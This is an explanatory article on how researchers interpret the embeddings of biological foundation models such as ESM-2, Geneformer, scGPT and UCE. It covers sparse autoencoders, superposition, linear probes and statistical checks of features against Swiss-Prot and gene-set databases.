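# Interpreting the embeddings of biological foundation models

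## What is stored in the embedding of a protein, a genome or a cell?

A biological foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad, unlabelled biological data, such as protein sequences, DNA, or measurements of gene activity in single cells, and reused for many tasks. The model turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a simple classifier can often use to predict a cell's type or a protein's function. It is much harder to establish what the individual numbers mean, because an embedding has hundreds or thousands of them and training doesn't require any one of them to represent anything in particular. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network represents and how it computes its output. They developed their methods mostly on language models and have only recently applied them to biological ones.

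*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways researchers use embeddings. They either train the model a little further for a specific task or use the embedding without further training, which is called zero-shot use. Zero-shot use therefore depends heavily on the information the original training left in the embedding.

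### Proteins and DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds. A protein model takes each amino acid in the chain (a "residue") as one token, the unit of input. ESM-2, released by Meta researchers in 2022, is trained to assign a probability to each possible amino acid at positions where the residue has been hidden, about 15% of the chain. This is possible because evolution leaves regularities in protein sequences. For instance, two residues that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so one is evidence about the other. The research organisation Biohub trained a later model in the same line, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion sequences, and describes the objective as predicting "the amino acids that evolution selects" (Biohub, 2026). Neither training task uses labels for structure or function, so any information about folding in the embedding is there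 because it helps the model predict amino acids.

Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a research institute in California, developed with several partners. Its tokens are single nucleotides (A, C, G and T), and it is trained to predict each one from all those before it. The training data span bacteria, plants, animals and the viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Evo 2*, an Arc Institute retrospective that accompanied the model's publication in *Nature* in 2026. For safety reasons, the developers left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells. Because Evo 2 reads in one direction, a nucleotide's embedding can't draw on the DNA that follows it, whereas a residue's embedding in ESM-2 can draw on both sides of the chain. At the first letter of a gene, Evo 2's embedding can therefore reflect the rest of the gene only to the extent that it can be inferred from that letter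 and the DNA upstream.

Inside all these models, computation starts from a table. Each token gets a starting vector, the same one for every alanine or every letter G. A stack of layers then revises it. If x₀ is the starting vector and fₗ is what layer l computes, then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ and the vectors of other tokens).

Each layer adds to a token's vector and passes the running sum, called the residual stream, to the next layer. In a transformer, the most common architecture, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and a small network that processes each token separately. Evo 2 mixes attention with convolution, which combines tokens through learned filters, but its blocks also add to a running vector. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the prediction. "The embedding" is therefore ambiguous unless the layer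 is specified. At layer 0, the vector for an alanine encodes little beyond the amino acid's identity, but twenty layers later it may reflect the residue's position in the protein and what surrounds it.

### Single cells

Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genome, but a cell uses only some of its genes at any time. To use a gene, the cell copies it into RNA, which for most of these genes serves as the template for a protein. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies. The laboratory isolates cells in droplets or in the wells of a plate, breaks them open, tags each cell's RNA with a barcode, sequences it and counts the molecules from each gene in each cell. The result is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene, in which most entries are zero. A zero can mean that the gene was inactive or that the method missed its RNA. Cellular Intelligence, a biotechnology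 company, stated in announcing a study of measurement noise that many existing technologies capture fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules. Counts also shift with the laboratory procedure, and a shift of this kind that has nothing to do with biology is called a batch effect.

Models of single cells treat each gene as a token, but genes have no natural order, unlike words in a sentence, and their counts matter. Geneformer and scGPT, the two models that interpretability researchers have studied most, handle order and counts differently. For example, a cell might yield 50 copies of gene A, 12 of gene B and 4 of gene C, where the typical counts across the training cells are 100, 6 and 1. Geneformer divides each count by the typical one (after correcting for the total number of molecules in the cell), which gives 0.5, 2 and 4. It then sorts the genes by these values, so the cell becomes the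 list C, B, A, without the sizes of the counts. This method is meant to lower the rank of genes that are highly active in every cell and raise genes with low but informative counts, including many transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on or off. scGPT keeps a value with every gene. It sorts the non-zero counts within the cell into bins, which puts A in the top bin and C in the lowest, the reverse of Geneformer's order.

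*Universal Cell Embeddings* (Rosen, Roohani and colleagues, 2023) describes scGPT's expression values as binned, while the preprint *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) calls the encoding continuous. Both are partly right, since scGPT bins the counts and then passes the bin number through a small network as a quantity. It is trained to predict the expression values of hidden genes from the rest of the cell. Kendiukhov lists Geneformer's training objective as next-token prediction, which appears to be a mistake. Geneformer's developers hid 15% of the genes in each ranked list and trained the model to predict the missing ones, so a gene's vector can draw on the whole list, not only on the genes ranked above it.

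A model can do well at either task by storing which genes tend to be active in the same cells (their co-expression), without storing which genes control which. Kendiukhov opens his paper by asking whether the model stores this regulatory information anyway.

His experiment also shows how much there is to interpret. He ran 2,000 cells from a leukaemia cell line through a version of Geneformer with 18 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. The average cell had 2,028 genes in its list, so it produced about 42 million numbers (2,028 × 18 × 1,152). The whole set took up 336 gigabytes.

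### One vector for a whole cell

To compare two cells or two proteins, researchers need a single vector for each, called a pooled embedding, rather than one for every gene or amino acid. *General-purpose pre-trained large cellular models for single-cell transcriptomics* describes the two usual ways of getting it. One is to pool the vectors of all the genes, most simply by averaging them. The other is to add a special token to the input, often labelled CLS, that doesn't represent any gene, and to use its vector after attention has moved information into it from the other tokens.

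Averaging token embeddings is convenient but loses information. If a property appears in only 5 residues of a 500-residue protein, averaging shrinks its contribution to a hundredth, and the pooled vector no longer records which residues had it. A small catalytic site can therefore be easy to detect in the token embeddings but almost undetectable in their mean. A result about token embeddings does not necessarily hold for pooled ones, or vice versa.

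The main output of two models is a pooled vector. One is Universal Cell Embedding (UCE), from Rosen and colleagues at Stanford, which starts with a weighted random sample of the genes that a cell expresses. *Single-cell foundation modeling with species-native protein tokens links regenerative competence*, which applies UCE to frog and mouse cells, specifies that the published model's sample has 1,024 entries, with repeats, and that a gene's chance of selection grows with the logarithm of its count. UCE then replaces each gene with a precomputed ESM-2 embedding of the protein it codes for. It groups the genes by chromosome, puts a CLS token in front and runs the sequence through 33 layers. The final CLS vector, 1,280 numbers long, is the cell's embedding.

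UCE learns this vector by training to predict whether a cell expressed a given gene. The procedure hides 20% of the expressed genes before sampling. A small network then receives the cell's vector and the protein embedding of a query gene, which is either one of the hidden genes or one whose count was actually zero, and predicts whether the cell expressed it. The vector is the network's only information about the cell, so anything that helps to distinguish expressed genes from unexpressed ones has to fit into its 1,280 numbers.

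Rosen and colleagues trained UCE on 36 million cells without cell-type labels, then used the labels to check the embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of human macrophages, a type of immune cell, separately for each of 73 tissues. For 53 of the 73, the nearest average of any cell type was that of macrophages from another tissue. They call this organisation emergent, which is fair for cells within one species. Some of the alignment between species, however, was already in UCE's input, because the mouse and human versions of a gene usually code for similar proteins, and ESM-2 gives these proteins similar vectors.

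TranscriptFormer applies a similar approach to a wider range of species. Its developers trained it on up to 112 million cells from 12 species, including sponge, yeast and the malaria parasite. The preprint, *A Cross-Species Generative Cell Atlas Across 1.5 Billion Years of Evolution*, describes a generative model that jointly represents which genes a cell expresses and at what level. News coverage likened the training to filling in missing words. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA desarrollada por Stanford* (2026) reported in September that UCE and TranscriptFormer had appeared in *Nature* and *Science*. The macrophage figures come from the UCE preprint, which had been circulating since 2023.

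Infobae reports that in TranscriptFormer's embedding space, sponge cells called choanocytes lie close to the neurons of a worm and a frog, even though sponges have no neurons. The sponge's "neuroid" cells, named for their resemblance to neurons, lie closer to a frog's gland cells. This may be a real clue to how neurons evolved. But the distance between cells in the space doesn't show which genes or cellular processes bring the choanocyte near the neuron, and a biologist would want to know that before trusting the result.

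### Why one coordinate seldom has one meaning

A linear probe is the simplest way to test what an embedding contains. It is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on embeddings without changing the model. For an embedding with entries x₁ to x_d, the probe computes a score w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the score predicts some property. Rosen and colleagues trained such a classifier on UCE embeddings from one atlas of immune cells and applied it to B cells, which make antibodies, from another atlas. It separated memory cells, which have already met their target, from naive cells, and the activity of known marker genes agreed with this separation. *scTab*, a study of cell-type classifiers, also includes a linear probe, a logistic regression fitted to UCE embeddings of 1.5 million cells.

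A successful probe shows that the embedding contains the information and that a weighted sum of its coordinates can extract it. The weights usually spread over many coordinates, because training rewards good predictions and does little to favor giving each property its own coordinate. Suppose a model's first coordinate tracks cell division and its second tracks inflammation. If we rotated the plane of these two coordinates by 45 degrees and adjusted the weights of every layer to match, the predictions would stay the same, but each coordinate would mix division and inflammation. The natural candidates for meaningful units are therefore directions in the space, which need not line up with the coordinates.

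Superposition, in which an embedding stores more concepts than it has dimensions, makes individual coordinates even harder to interpret. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart, which could represent cell division, inflammation and insulin production. Projecting the embedding onto an arrow measures how strongly that concept is present. If cell division alone is present at strength 1, the projection is 1 on its own arrow and −0.5 on each of the others. Setting negative values to zero leaves only cell division, so the plane can store three concepts in two numbers without confusing them. But if the cell division arrow points along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate is 1 for cell division and −0.5 for both of the other concepts, so it has no single meaning.

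Superposition is useful only when few concepts are active at once, because concepts that occur together interfere. If division has strength 1 and inflammation 0.4, the value along the inflammation arrow is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so inflammation is not detected. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the embedding is zero.

Directions interfere less with one another when a space has more dimensions. Two arrows 120° apart in a plane have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of −0.5. Two random directions in Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, positive or negative, so thousands can share the space with little interference. The hypothesis that biological models store concepts this way comes from work on language models, and Kendiukhov adopts it to argue that Geneformer could hold thousands of biological concepts. Researchers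 try to recover these concepts with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Some properties may follow a curve or curved surface (a manifold) rather than a single direction, such as a cell's stage of development, which changes gradually.

### What a successful interpretation would have to show

If a direction in Geneformer represents cell division, cells from donors and laboratories outside the original sample should also vary along it, and a second run of the method that found it should find it again. The genes with the highest readings along the direction should also overlap, more than expected by chance, with genes that biologists already associate with cell division.

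Even then, the model might not use the direction. A linear probe can't show whether it does, because a property can be readable from an embedding without affecting the model's predictions. To test this, researchers can remove the direction from the residual stream and check whether predictions for cell-division genes get worse while predictions for other genes barely change.

A cell-division direction found in Geneformer could still come from the raw data or the method rather than from training. Genes for cell division rise and fall together in the raw counts, so ordinary clustering could group them without a neural network. A procedure that always returns thousands of directions will also return some that match a known gene list by chance, perhaps even from a network with random weights. Researchers therefore have to run the same procedure on the raw counts and on an untrained copy of the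 model. If either produces the cell-division direction just as well, finding it in Geneformer is no evidence that Geneformer learned it.

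## How does a sparse autoencoder split an embedding into features?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on embeddings collected from a foundation model, whose weights stay fixed. The SAE's encoder turns each embedding into a long list of activations, most of them zero, and its decoder approximates the embedding from the few nonzero ones. Each activation measures the strength of one feature, which is a direction in the embedding space, on that input. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

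### The equations

Let x be an embedding of d numbers and n the number of features, usually several times larger than d. The standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe it for OpenAI's language models, is

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The vector b is a learned offset, roughly the typical embedding, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Each of the n rows of the matrix E gives one feature's reading, a weighted sum of the numbers in x − b. The encoder then adds the vector c, whose negative entries act as thresholds. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves the activations z. The n columns of the matrix D are the feature directions v₁ to vₙ, together called the dictionary. The rebuilt embedding is x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + … + zₙvₙ.

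The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations, multiplied by a positive number λ that the user sets. Without this L1 penalty, nothing in the loss would push most features to zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize the average loss.

Penalizing the number of active features would be closer to the goal, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Penalizing the sum of the activations works instead, but it also shrinks them. If x − b is exactly 2v₁ and v₁ has length 1, an activation of a gives a loss of (2 − a)² + λa. The minimum is at a = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the best activation is 1.9, although the true strength is 2. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so users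 commonly fix the directions at length 1.

The TopK version controls the number of active features directly:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. It uses the same decoder but has no penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. On language models, Gao and colleagues found that TopK rebuilt embeddings more accurately than ReLU with the same number of active features. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, preferred ReLU after tests on simulated gene-expression data, where TopK was less robust and gave more redundant features. These results may not conflict, because Schuster's main comparison used embeddings with only four dimensions and set k as a percentage of the dictionary, whereas Gao and colleagues kept at most a few hundred features out of thousands or millions.

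TopK also gives every token exactly k features, even if some tokens need more than others. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B tokens, so k becomes the average number of features per token.

### Three directions in a plane

The three arrows 120 degrees apart, for cell division, inflammation and insulin production, can be used to build an SAE small enough to compute by hand. Their coordinates are v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). In this SAE, they are both the rows of E and the columns of D, and b and c are zero.

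| Embedding x | Readings along v₁, v₂, v₃ | Activations after ReLU | Rebuilt embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2v₁ | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2v₁, exact |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂, half the length |

In the first row, only cell division is present, and ReLU removes the interference along the other two arrows. In the second row, cell division and inflammation are both present at strength 1, and each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. The decoder would rebuild the embedding exactly from (1, 1, 0), so the dictionary is adequate, but the encoder doesn't produce those activations.

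A different encoder can't fix this. The three arrows sum to zero, so their readings from any row of E also sum to zero. If a row's reading for v₁ is 1, its readings for v₂ and v₃ must sum to −1, so at least one of those two concepts will lower the reading for cell division whenever it is also present.

Positive overlaps cause a different error. If v₂ were 60 degrees from v₁, their overlap would be +1/2, and the embedding 2v₁ would activate the inflammation feature at strength 1 in a cell with no inflammation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes this as the harmful kind of interference because it makes spurious activations more likely. A negative entry in c can suppress these activations, but it also hides real but weak inflammation.

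Trained networks can produce arrangements like these. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When features were often active together, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Triangles appeared in other settings. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to large networks.

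### Why sparsity should favour meaningful directions

Accurate reconstruction alone does little to show which directions are meaningful. In the plane, the activations (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) all rebuild the same embedding, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out. Their L1 penalties are 2λ, 5λ and 8λ, so the penalty favours (2, 0, 0), the description in which only cell division is present.

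The penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Suppose that every cell in the training data has exactly one of the three processes, at strength 1. The three arrows can describe each cell with a single activation of 1. A dictionary of left, right, up and down can also rebuild every cell exactly, but an inflamed cell then requires 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", which add up to 1.37. The lower penalty therefore pushes training toward the arrows that match the processes.

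This reasoning assumes that a network computes features of its input, represents each as a single direction, combines them by addition, and has only a few active at once. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) sets out these assumptions for language models. A cell's position in the cycle of growth and division is a plausible exception to the single-direction assumption, because it returns to its starting point and might lie on a closed curve. An SAE would have to cover such a curve with several directions.

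Sparsity can also favour the wrong directions. If inflammation accompanied division in nearly every training cell, one feature pointing along v₁ + v₂ would describe both with a single activation, so sparsity would favour merging them. Gao and colleagues point out that in the extreme case of k = 1 and an unlimited dictionary, an SAE could give every embedding its own direction and rebuild everything perfectly without finding any structure.

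### Choosing a layer, a unit and a size

An SAE usually works on the embeddings from one layer. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, expecting it to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. Kendiukhov trained a separate SAE for each of Geneformer's 18 layers. Only 2–3% of the features in a layer closely matched the direction of a feature in the next layer. Some of this mismatch may come from the SAEs rather than Geneformer, since two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. Training two SAEs on the same layer and matching their features would show how much.

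The user also chooses between token and pooled embeddings. Only an SAE trained on token embeddings can show which residue or gene activates a feature. The user can also pool the features after encoding. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts how proteins bind small molecules, taking each feature's maximum over all the tokens. Unlike an average, the maximum doesn't shrink when only a few tokens activate the feature.

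Dictionary sizes vary widely. Kendiukhov used four features per dimension, while Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used roughly 10,000 features for the 320 dimensions of a small ESM-2. Schuster used 10,000 for a cell model called multiDGD, whose embeddings have only 20 dimensions. The average cell had about 186 active features, which is sparse relative to the dictionary but about nine times the number of dimensions in the embedding.

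A larger k or a smaller λ lets the SAE use more features, which makes its reconstructions more accurate but harder to interpret. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) replaced one layer's embeddings in ESM-2 with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's amino acid predictions worsened. They worsened a lot with fewer than 10 active features per residue and hardly at all with more than 100, but a biologist would then have more than 100 features to interpret at every residue.

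### Variance explained and dead features

The most common measure of reconstruction is variance explained. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average embedding. For a dataset of just the two embeddings in the table, the SAE's error is 0 + 0.25 and the error from guessing the average is 1.5. The variance explained is therefore 1 − 0.25/1.5, or 83%, even though the SAE rebuilt one of the two embeddings at half strength.

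Kendiukhov's SAEs explain between 77% and 85% of the variance in Geneformer, depending on the layer, and between 86% and 94% in scGPT. The scGPT figures may be higher because he used 32 features per embedding (k = 32) for both models, and 32 directions can cover more of scGPT's 512 dimensions than of Geneformer's 1,152. This is likelier than his suggestion that scGPT's dictionary is less extreme for its smaller embeddings, since both dictionaries have four features per dimension. The training cells also differed, so the figures don't show that scGPT is easier to interpret.

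Variance explained also doesn't measure how much the missing part matters to the model. When Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions from their largest SAE into GPT-4, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on another common scale, which compares how much the reconstructions worsen predictions with how much setting the embeddings to zero does. Zeroing worsens predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale.

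Training can also leave many features dead, meaning that they no longer activate on any of the data. When a feature's activation is zero, gradient descent gets no signal for changing its weights, so dead features tend to stay dead. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of features dead in tests without countermeasures. To reduce this, they started each encoder row as a copy of the feature's direction and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead. Parsan and colleagues and Migliorini and colleagues both adopted the extra loss term.

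How many features count as dead depends on how much data researchers check. Gao and colleagues called a feature dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. Kendiukhov checked 100,000 gene positions, about 49 cells' worth, and found that 419 of Geneformer's 82,944 features were dead. Having so few dead features is a good result, but a feature counted as alive if it activated even once.

### Features of genes and features of cells

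Geneformer and scGPT produce one vector per gene per cell, which makes their features harder to interpret than those of a protein model. For example, three features could all be active on CDK1, a gene involved in cell division, in a dividing cell, yet represent different things. A feature active on CDK1 in every cell, dividing or not, would represent the gene. One active on every gene in a dividing cell would represent the cell's state. One active only on cell-division genes in dividing cells would represent both.

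To tell these kinds of feature apart, researchers need each feature's activations across both genes and cells. Kendiukhov labelled features by the 20 genes with the highest average activation. This works for the first and third kinds, but a pure cell-state feature has similar activations on all genes, so its top 20 genes could be almost arbitrary.

The training cells also limit what an SAE can find. Kendiukhov's main SAEs for Geneformer used a million vectors per layer, all from 2,000 cells of one leukaemia line, K562. A state found in 1% of those cells would appear in only 20 of them. Most of the variation between the vectors probably comes from differences between genes, which would favour learning gene features over cell-state features. Anything the vectors all share goes into the offset b and needs no feature. If no training cell makes insulin, the SAE has no examples from which to learn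 a direction for active insulin production, even if Geneformer has one. Kendiukhov later trained more SAEs on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung.

### Feature splitting and the number of features

With a larger dictionary, an SAE can replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A feature for immune cells might become separate features for B cells, T cells and macrophages. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes and found that some features in the larger dictionaries were missing from the smaller ones, while others resembled features the smaller ones already had. The paper concludes that the choice of size is subjective.

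Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, try to keep broad and narrow features in one dictionary. The user picks several sizes, for instance the first 100 features, the first 1,000 and all 10,000. For each size m, the decoder rebuilds the embedding from the first m features alone, and the loss adds up the errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂₍ₘ₎‖²

Here x̂₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first m features. The first 100 features must reconstruct the embedding reasonably well on their own, so they should capture broad properties, with later features adding detail. The benefit for protein models is uncertain. Parsan and colleagues found that Matryoshka and TopK SAEs matched the same number of known biological concepts in a large version of ESM-2, while TopK matched more in a small one. They didn't report how group sizes affected the result.

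In every version, researchers choose the number of features, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the model holds. Kendiukhov gave each of 18 layers in Geneformer a dictionary of 4,608 features, for a total of 82,944, of which 419 were dead. From the remaining features, he writes that Geneformer represents "at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions", a compression of more than seventyfold. That figure divides the total for all the layers by the dimensions of one. Within a layer the ratio is about four, because he chose a dictionary four times as large as the embedding.

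Counting the features that stay alive in an oversized dictionary may not show how many features an embedding contains, because the count can depend on the dictionary's size. Schuster's 10,000-feature SAEs, trained on the same bone marrow cells, kept 5,318 live features for multiDGD and 7,073 for Geneformer. The multiDGD count was stable when she repeated the training from different random starting points, but in her tests on that model, the number of active features rose with the size of the dictionary, and rose faster when λ was smaller. Schuster chose 10,000 "in favor of redundant features over a lack of sensitivity", so some of the live features may well be near-copies of one another.

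## How can a feature be checked against known biology?

To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually compare its activations with existing biological labels. A feature in a protein model is active on particular residues, so they can check it against a database that labels positions in proteins. A feature in a cell model is active on particular genes, so they usually test whether those genes belong to a known group.

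### Comparing residues with Swiss-Prot

Swiss-Prot is the part of the protein database UniProt that experts curate by hand. Its entries record where a protein chain has domains (sections that fold or function as a unit), binding sites and chemical modifications. Simon and Zou turned these records into yes-or-no labels for every residue of 50,000 proteins, covering 433 concepts such as zinc fingers and disulfide bonds.

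To score a feature against a concept, they first divide its activations by the highest value it reaches on any of the proteins, so that they run from 0 to 1. The feature counts as "on" at every residue where its activation exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of these residues that carry the label, and recall is the share of labelled regions in which the feature is on at least once. F1 combines the two:

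F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the proteins contain 40 zinc fingers, each 25 residues long. A feature is on at 100 residues, 80 of them inside zinc fingers, and it is on in 30 of the 40 zinc fingers. Its precision is 80/100 = 0.80, its recall as a share of zinc fingers is 30/40 = 0.75, and its F1 is 1.2/1.55, or about 0.774. If recall were the share of labelled residues instead, it would be 80/1,000 = 0.08, and F1 would drop to 0.145.

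Simon and Zou count recall by domain because many features are narrower than the labels. One of their features activates at only two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It made no false detections on the 45 examples in the test set, but its recall by residue was 0.011 because the domain is hundreds of residues long. Its recall by domain was 1.0, which is the fairer figure for a feature that detects a family of enzymes, although it doesn't show that the feature can locate the domain's boundaries.

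Counting by domain can also give a high score to a feature that contains no information. Suppose a label covers 40% of all residues, in stretches of 20, and a feature is active on a random 10% of residues. Its precision is 0.40. The chance that it misses all 20 residues of a stretch is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, so its recall is 0.88. Its F1 is therefore 0.55, which is above the 0.5 threshold Simon and Zou use for a match. This can happen only with common labels, because a random feature has very low precision on a rare one.

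*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, uses the same F1 score but subtracts a baseline. To get the baseline, it shifts the labels along the chain, moving any that run off the end back to the start, and scores the features again. The shifted labels cover as many residues as before but no longer line up with the biology, so any remaining F1 is due to chance.

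### Testing a list of genes

The Gene Ontology is the most widely used source of labels for genes. It is a hierarchy of terms that includes thousands of biological processes and lists the genes involved in each. KEGG and Reactome group genes into pathways, such as the steps that break down a sugar or pass a signal into the nucleus. Kendiukhov also used STRING, which records associations between proteins, and TRRUST, which lists transcription factors with their targets.

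He took the 20 genes on which a feature was most active and applied a one-sided Fisher's exact test, the standard enrichment test. It gives the probability that 20 genes drawn at random would overlap a gene set at least as much as the real 20 do. If the background has N genes, K of them in the pathway, and k of the n top genes belong to it, then

p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed from i = k to n,

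where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b genes from a. In these two illustrative cases, 5 of the top 20 genes are in the pathway:

| Background | Genes in the pathway | Expected in the top 20 | Probability of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 genes | 200 | 0.2 | 0.0000013 |
| 2,000 expressed genes | 150 | 1.5 | 0.0137 |

The same five hits are about ten thousand times more probable against the second background. In this example, most of the pathway's genes are expressed in the cells, so almost any list of expressed genes would contain some of them. The background should include only genes that could have reached the top 20, which excludes any the model never received. Kendiukhov's leukaemia cells had 2,028 genes each on average, though the number of distinct genes across all 2,000 cells must be larger. His description of the test gives the significance threshold but not the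 background.

Researchers test each feature against many gene sets, so they need to correct for chance matches. With 1,000 unrelated sets, about 50 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Kendiukhov used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / 1,000. The sets up to and including that rank count as significant, and on average no more than about 5% of them should be false matches. A p-value of 0.0000013 is within the limit even at rank 1, where the limit is 0.00005. A p-value of 0.0137 is within the limit only from rank 274 onward, so at least 273 other sets would need p-values as small.

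If the correction is applied to each feature separately, some features will still get labels by chance. Kendiukhov's dictionary for one Geneformer layer has 4,608 features. If their gene lists were random, up to 230 of them could get at least one label. He labelled roughly half, so this kind of chance can't explain most of his matches.

### Finding the genes that change a feature

A feature of a pooled embedding is active on a whole cell, so it has no list of top genes. To find genes associated with it, Schuster compared gene expression between cells where the feature is active and cells where it isn't. But many genes differ between two groups of cells without affecting the feature. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the input one gene at a time and measures how the feature responds.

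They begin with a cell x on which the feature is strongly active. Among the cells on which it is inactive, they find the one with the closest embedding, x′, which serves as the counterfactual: a similar cell without the feature. They then replace the expression of one gene g in x with its value in x′, run the altered cell through the model and the SAE, and record how far the activation z falls:

score of g = z(x) − z(x with gene g taken from x′)

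Suppose the activation is 2.0 and the gene HLA-DRA, which helps immune cells display fragments of microbes, has a high count in x and none in x′. If removing the gene lowers the activation to 1.4, its score is 0.6. A gene with the same value in both cells scores zero, however active it is. Claye and colleagues average the scores over three counterfactuals for each of the ten cells with the highest activation. For scGPT, which received 1,200 genes per cell, this requires up to 36,000 altered cells per feature.

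They compared the method with differential expression by replacing genes in each method's order of importance, and the feature's activation fell faster with their ordering. This is close to guaranteed, since they rank genes by how much replacing each one lowers the activation, but it does show that the genes with the largest expression differences are often not the ones the feature depends on. The method can also miss redundant genes. If either of two genes is enough to keep the feature active, replacing only one changes the activation little, so both get low scores.

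A high score means that the gene affects the feature inside the model. It doesn't mean that the gene controls anything in the cell.

To name the features, Claye and colleagues ranked all the genes by score and applied gene set enrichment analysis, which checks whether a pathway's genes cluster near the top. This test uses the whole ranking, not just the top 20 genes. They kept the best pathway for each feature and called its label weak if p was below 0.005 and strong if it was below 0.00005. They mention no correction for the number of pathways, and about five in 1,000 unrelated pathways would pass the weak threshold by chance. But they used the same thresholds for the model's individual coordinates, so the comparison between coordinates and features is fair.

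An immunologist also examined 20 features and 20 coordinates from each model without knowing which were which. The immunologist's labels were sometimes of a different kind from the pathway test's. For a feature of scVI, a smaller cell model, the test returned "positive regulation of canonical NF-kappaB signal transduction", while the immunologist wrote "activated antigen-presenting cells". Both labels fit a gene list that includes CD74, CCR7 and TNF. The Gene Ontology's process terms don't include cell types. Because only one expert took part, it is unknown how often another would have chosen the same names.

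### What can inflate a match

Simon and Zou compared about 10,000 features per layer with 433 concepts, or over four million pairs per layer. If a meaningless feature had one chance in a thousand of reaching an F1 of 0.5 on some rare concept, about ten of the 10,000 would do so. To guard against these chance matches, they split the proteins into two halves and counted a match only if its F1 exceeded 0.5 in both. If the halves were independent, the expected number of meaningless features that pass would drop from ten to 0.01. The Boltz-1 study instead shifted the labels and picked the best feature again, so its baseline is also the best of many features.

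Researchers also have to choose the threshold. Simon and Zou tried five values for each pair and kept the one with the highest F1, and *ProtSAE* (2025) does the same with eight. Choosing the threshold on the same proteins used for the final score makes that score too high. Simon and Zou used the first half of their data to select features, but their preprint doesn't specify whether they also used it to set the thresholds.

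Sampling can raise F1 too. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) includes a baseline method that tests whether a protein's codes in InterPro, a database of protein families and domains, predict whether a feature is active on it. The sample for each feature has up to 500 proteins with some activation and only 50 with none. If any activation counts as active, a code found in a random half of the proteins would have a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.65. The paper therefore shuffles the data across proteins to measure how well a chance match would score.

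Testing on held-out proteins helps less when they have close relatives in the other half of the data. Proteins that share an ancestor tend to have similar sequences and the same labels, so a feature that matches a concept by accident in one protein may also match it by accident in the protein's relatives. *VFUSE* (2026) measured this effect for probes that recognise virulence-related proteins from the embeddings of a protein-design model. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. At one layer, the score was 0.72 with a random split and 0.59 when the split kept related proteins together. The best probe's score fell less, from 0.88 to 0.82. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only 275 proteins.

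*Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) applies a strict version of this safeguard when training a protein model, removing every training protein with more than 30% sequence similarity to a test protein over 80% of its length. Simon and Zou don't mention any such grouping, so their two halves were probably less independent than the calculation above assumes.

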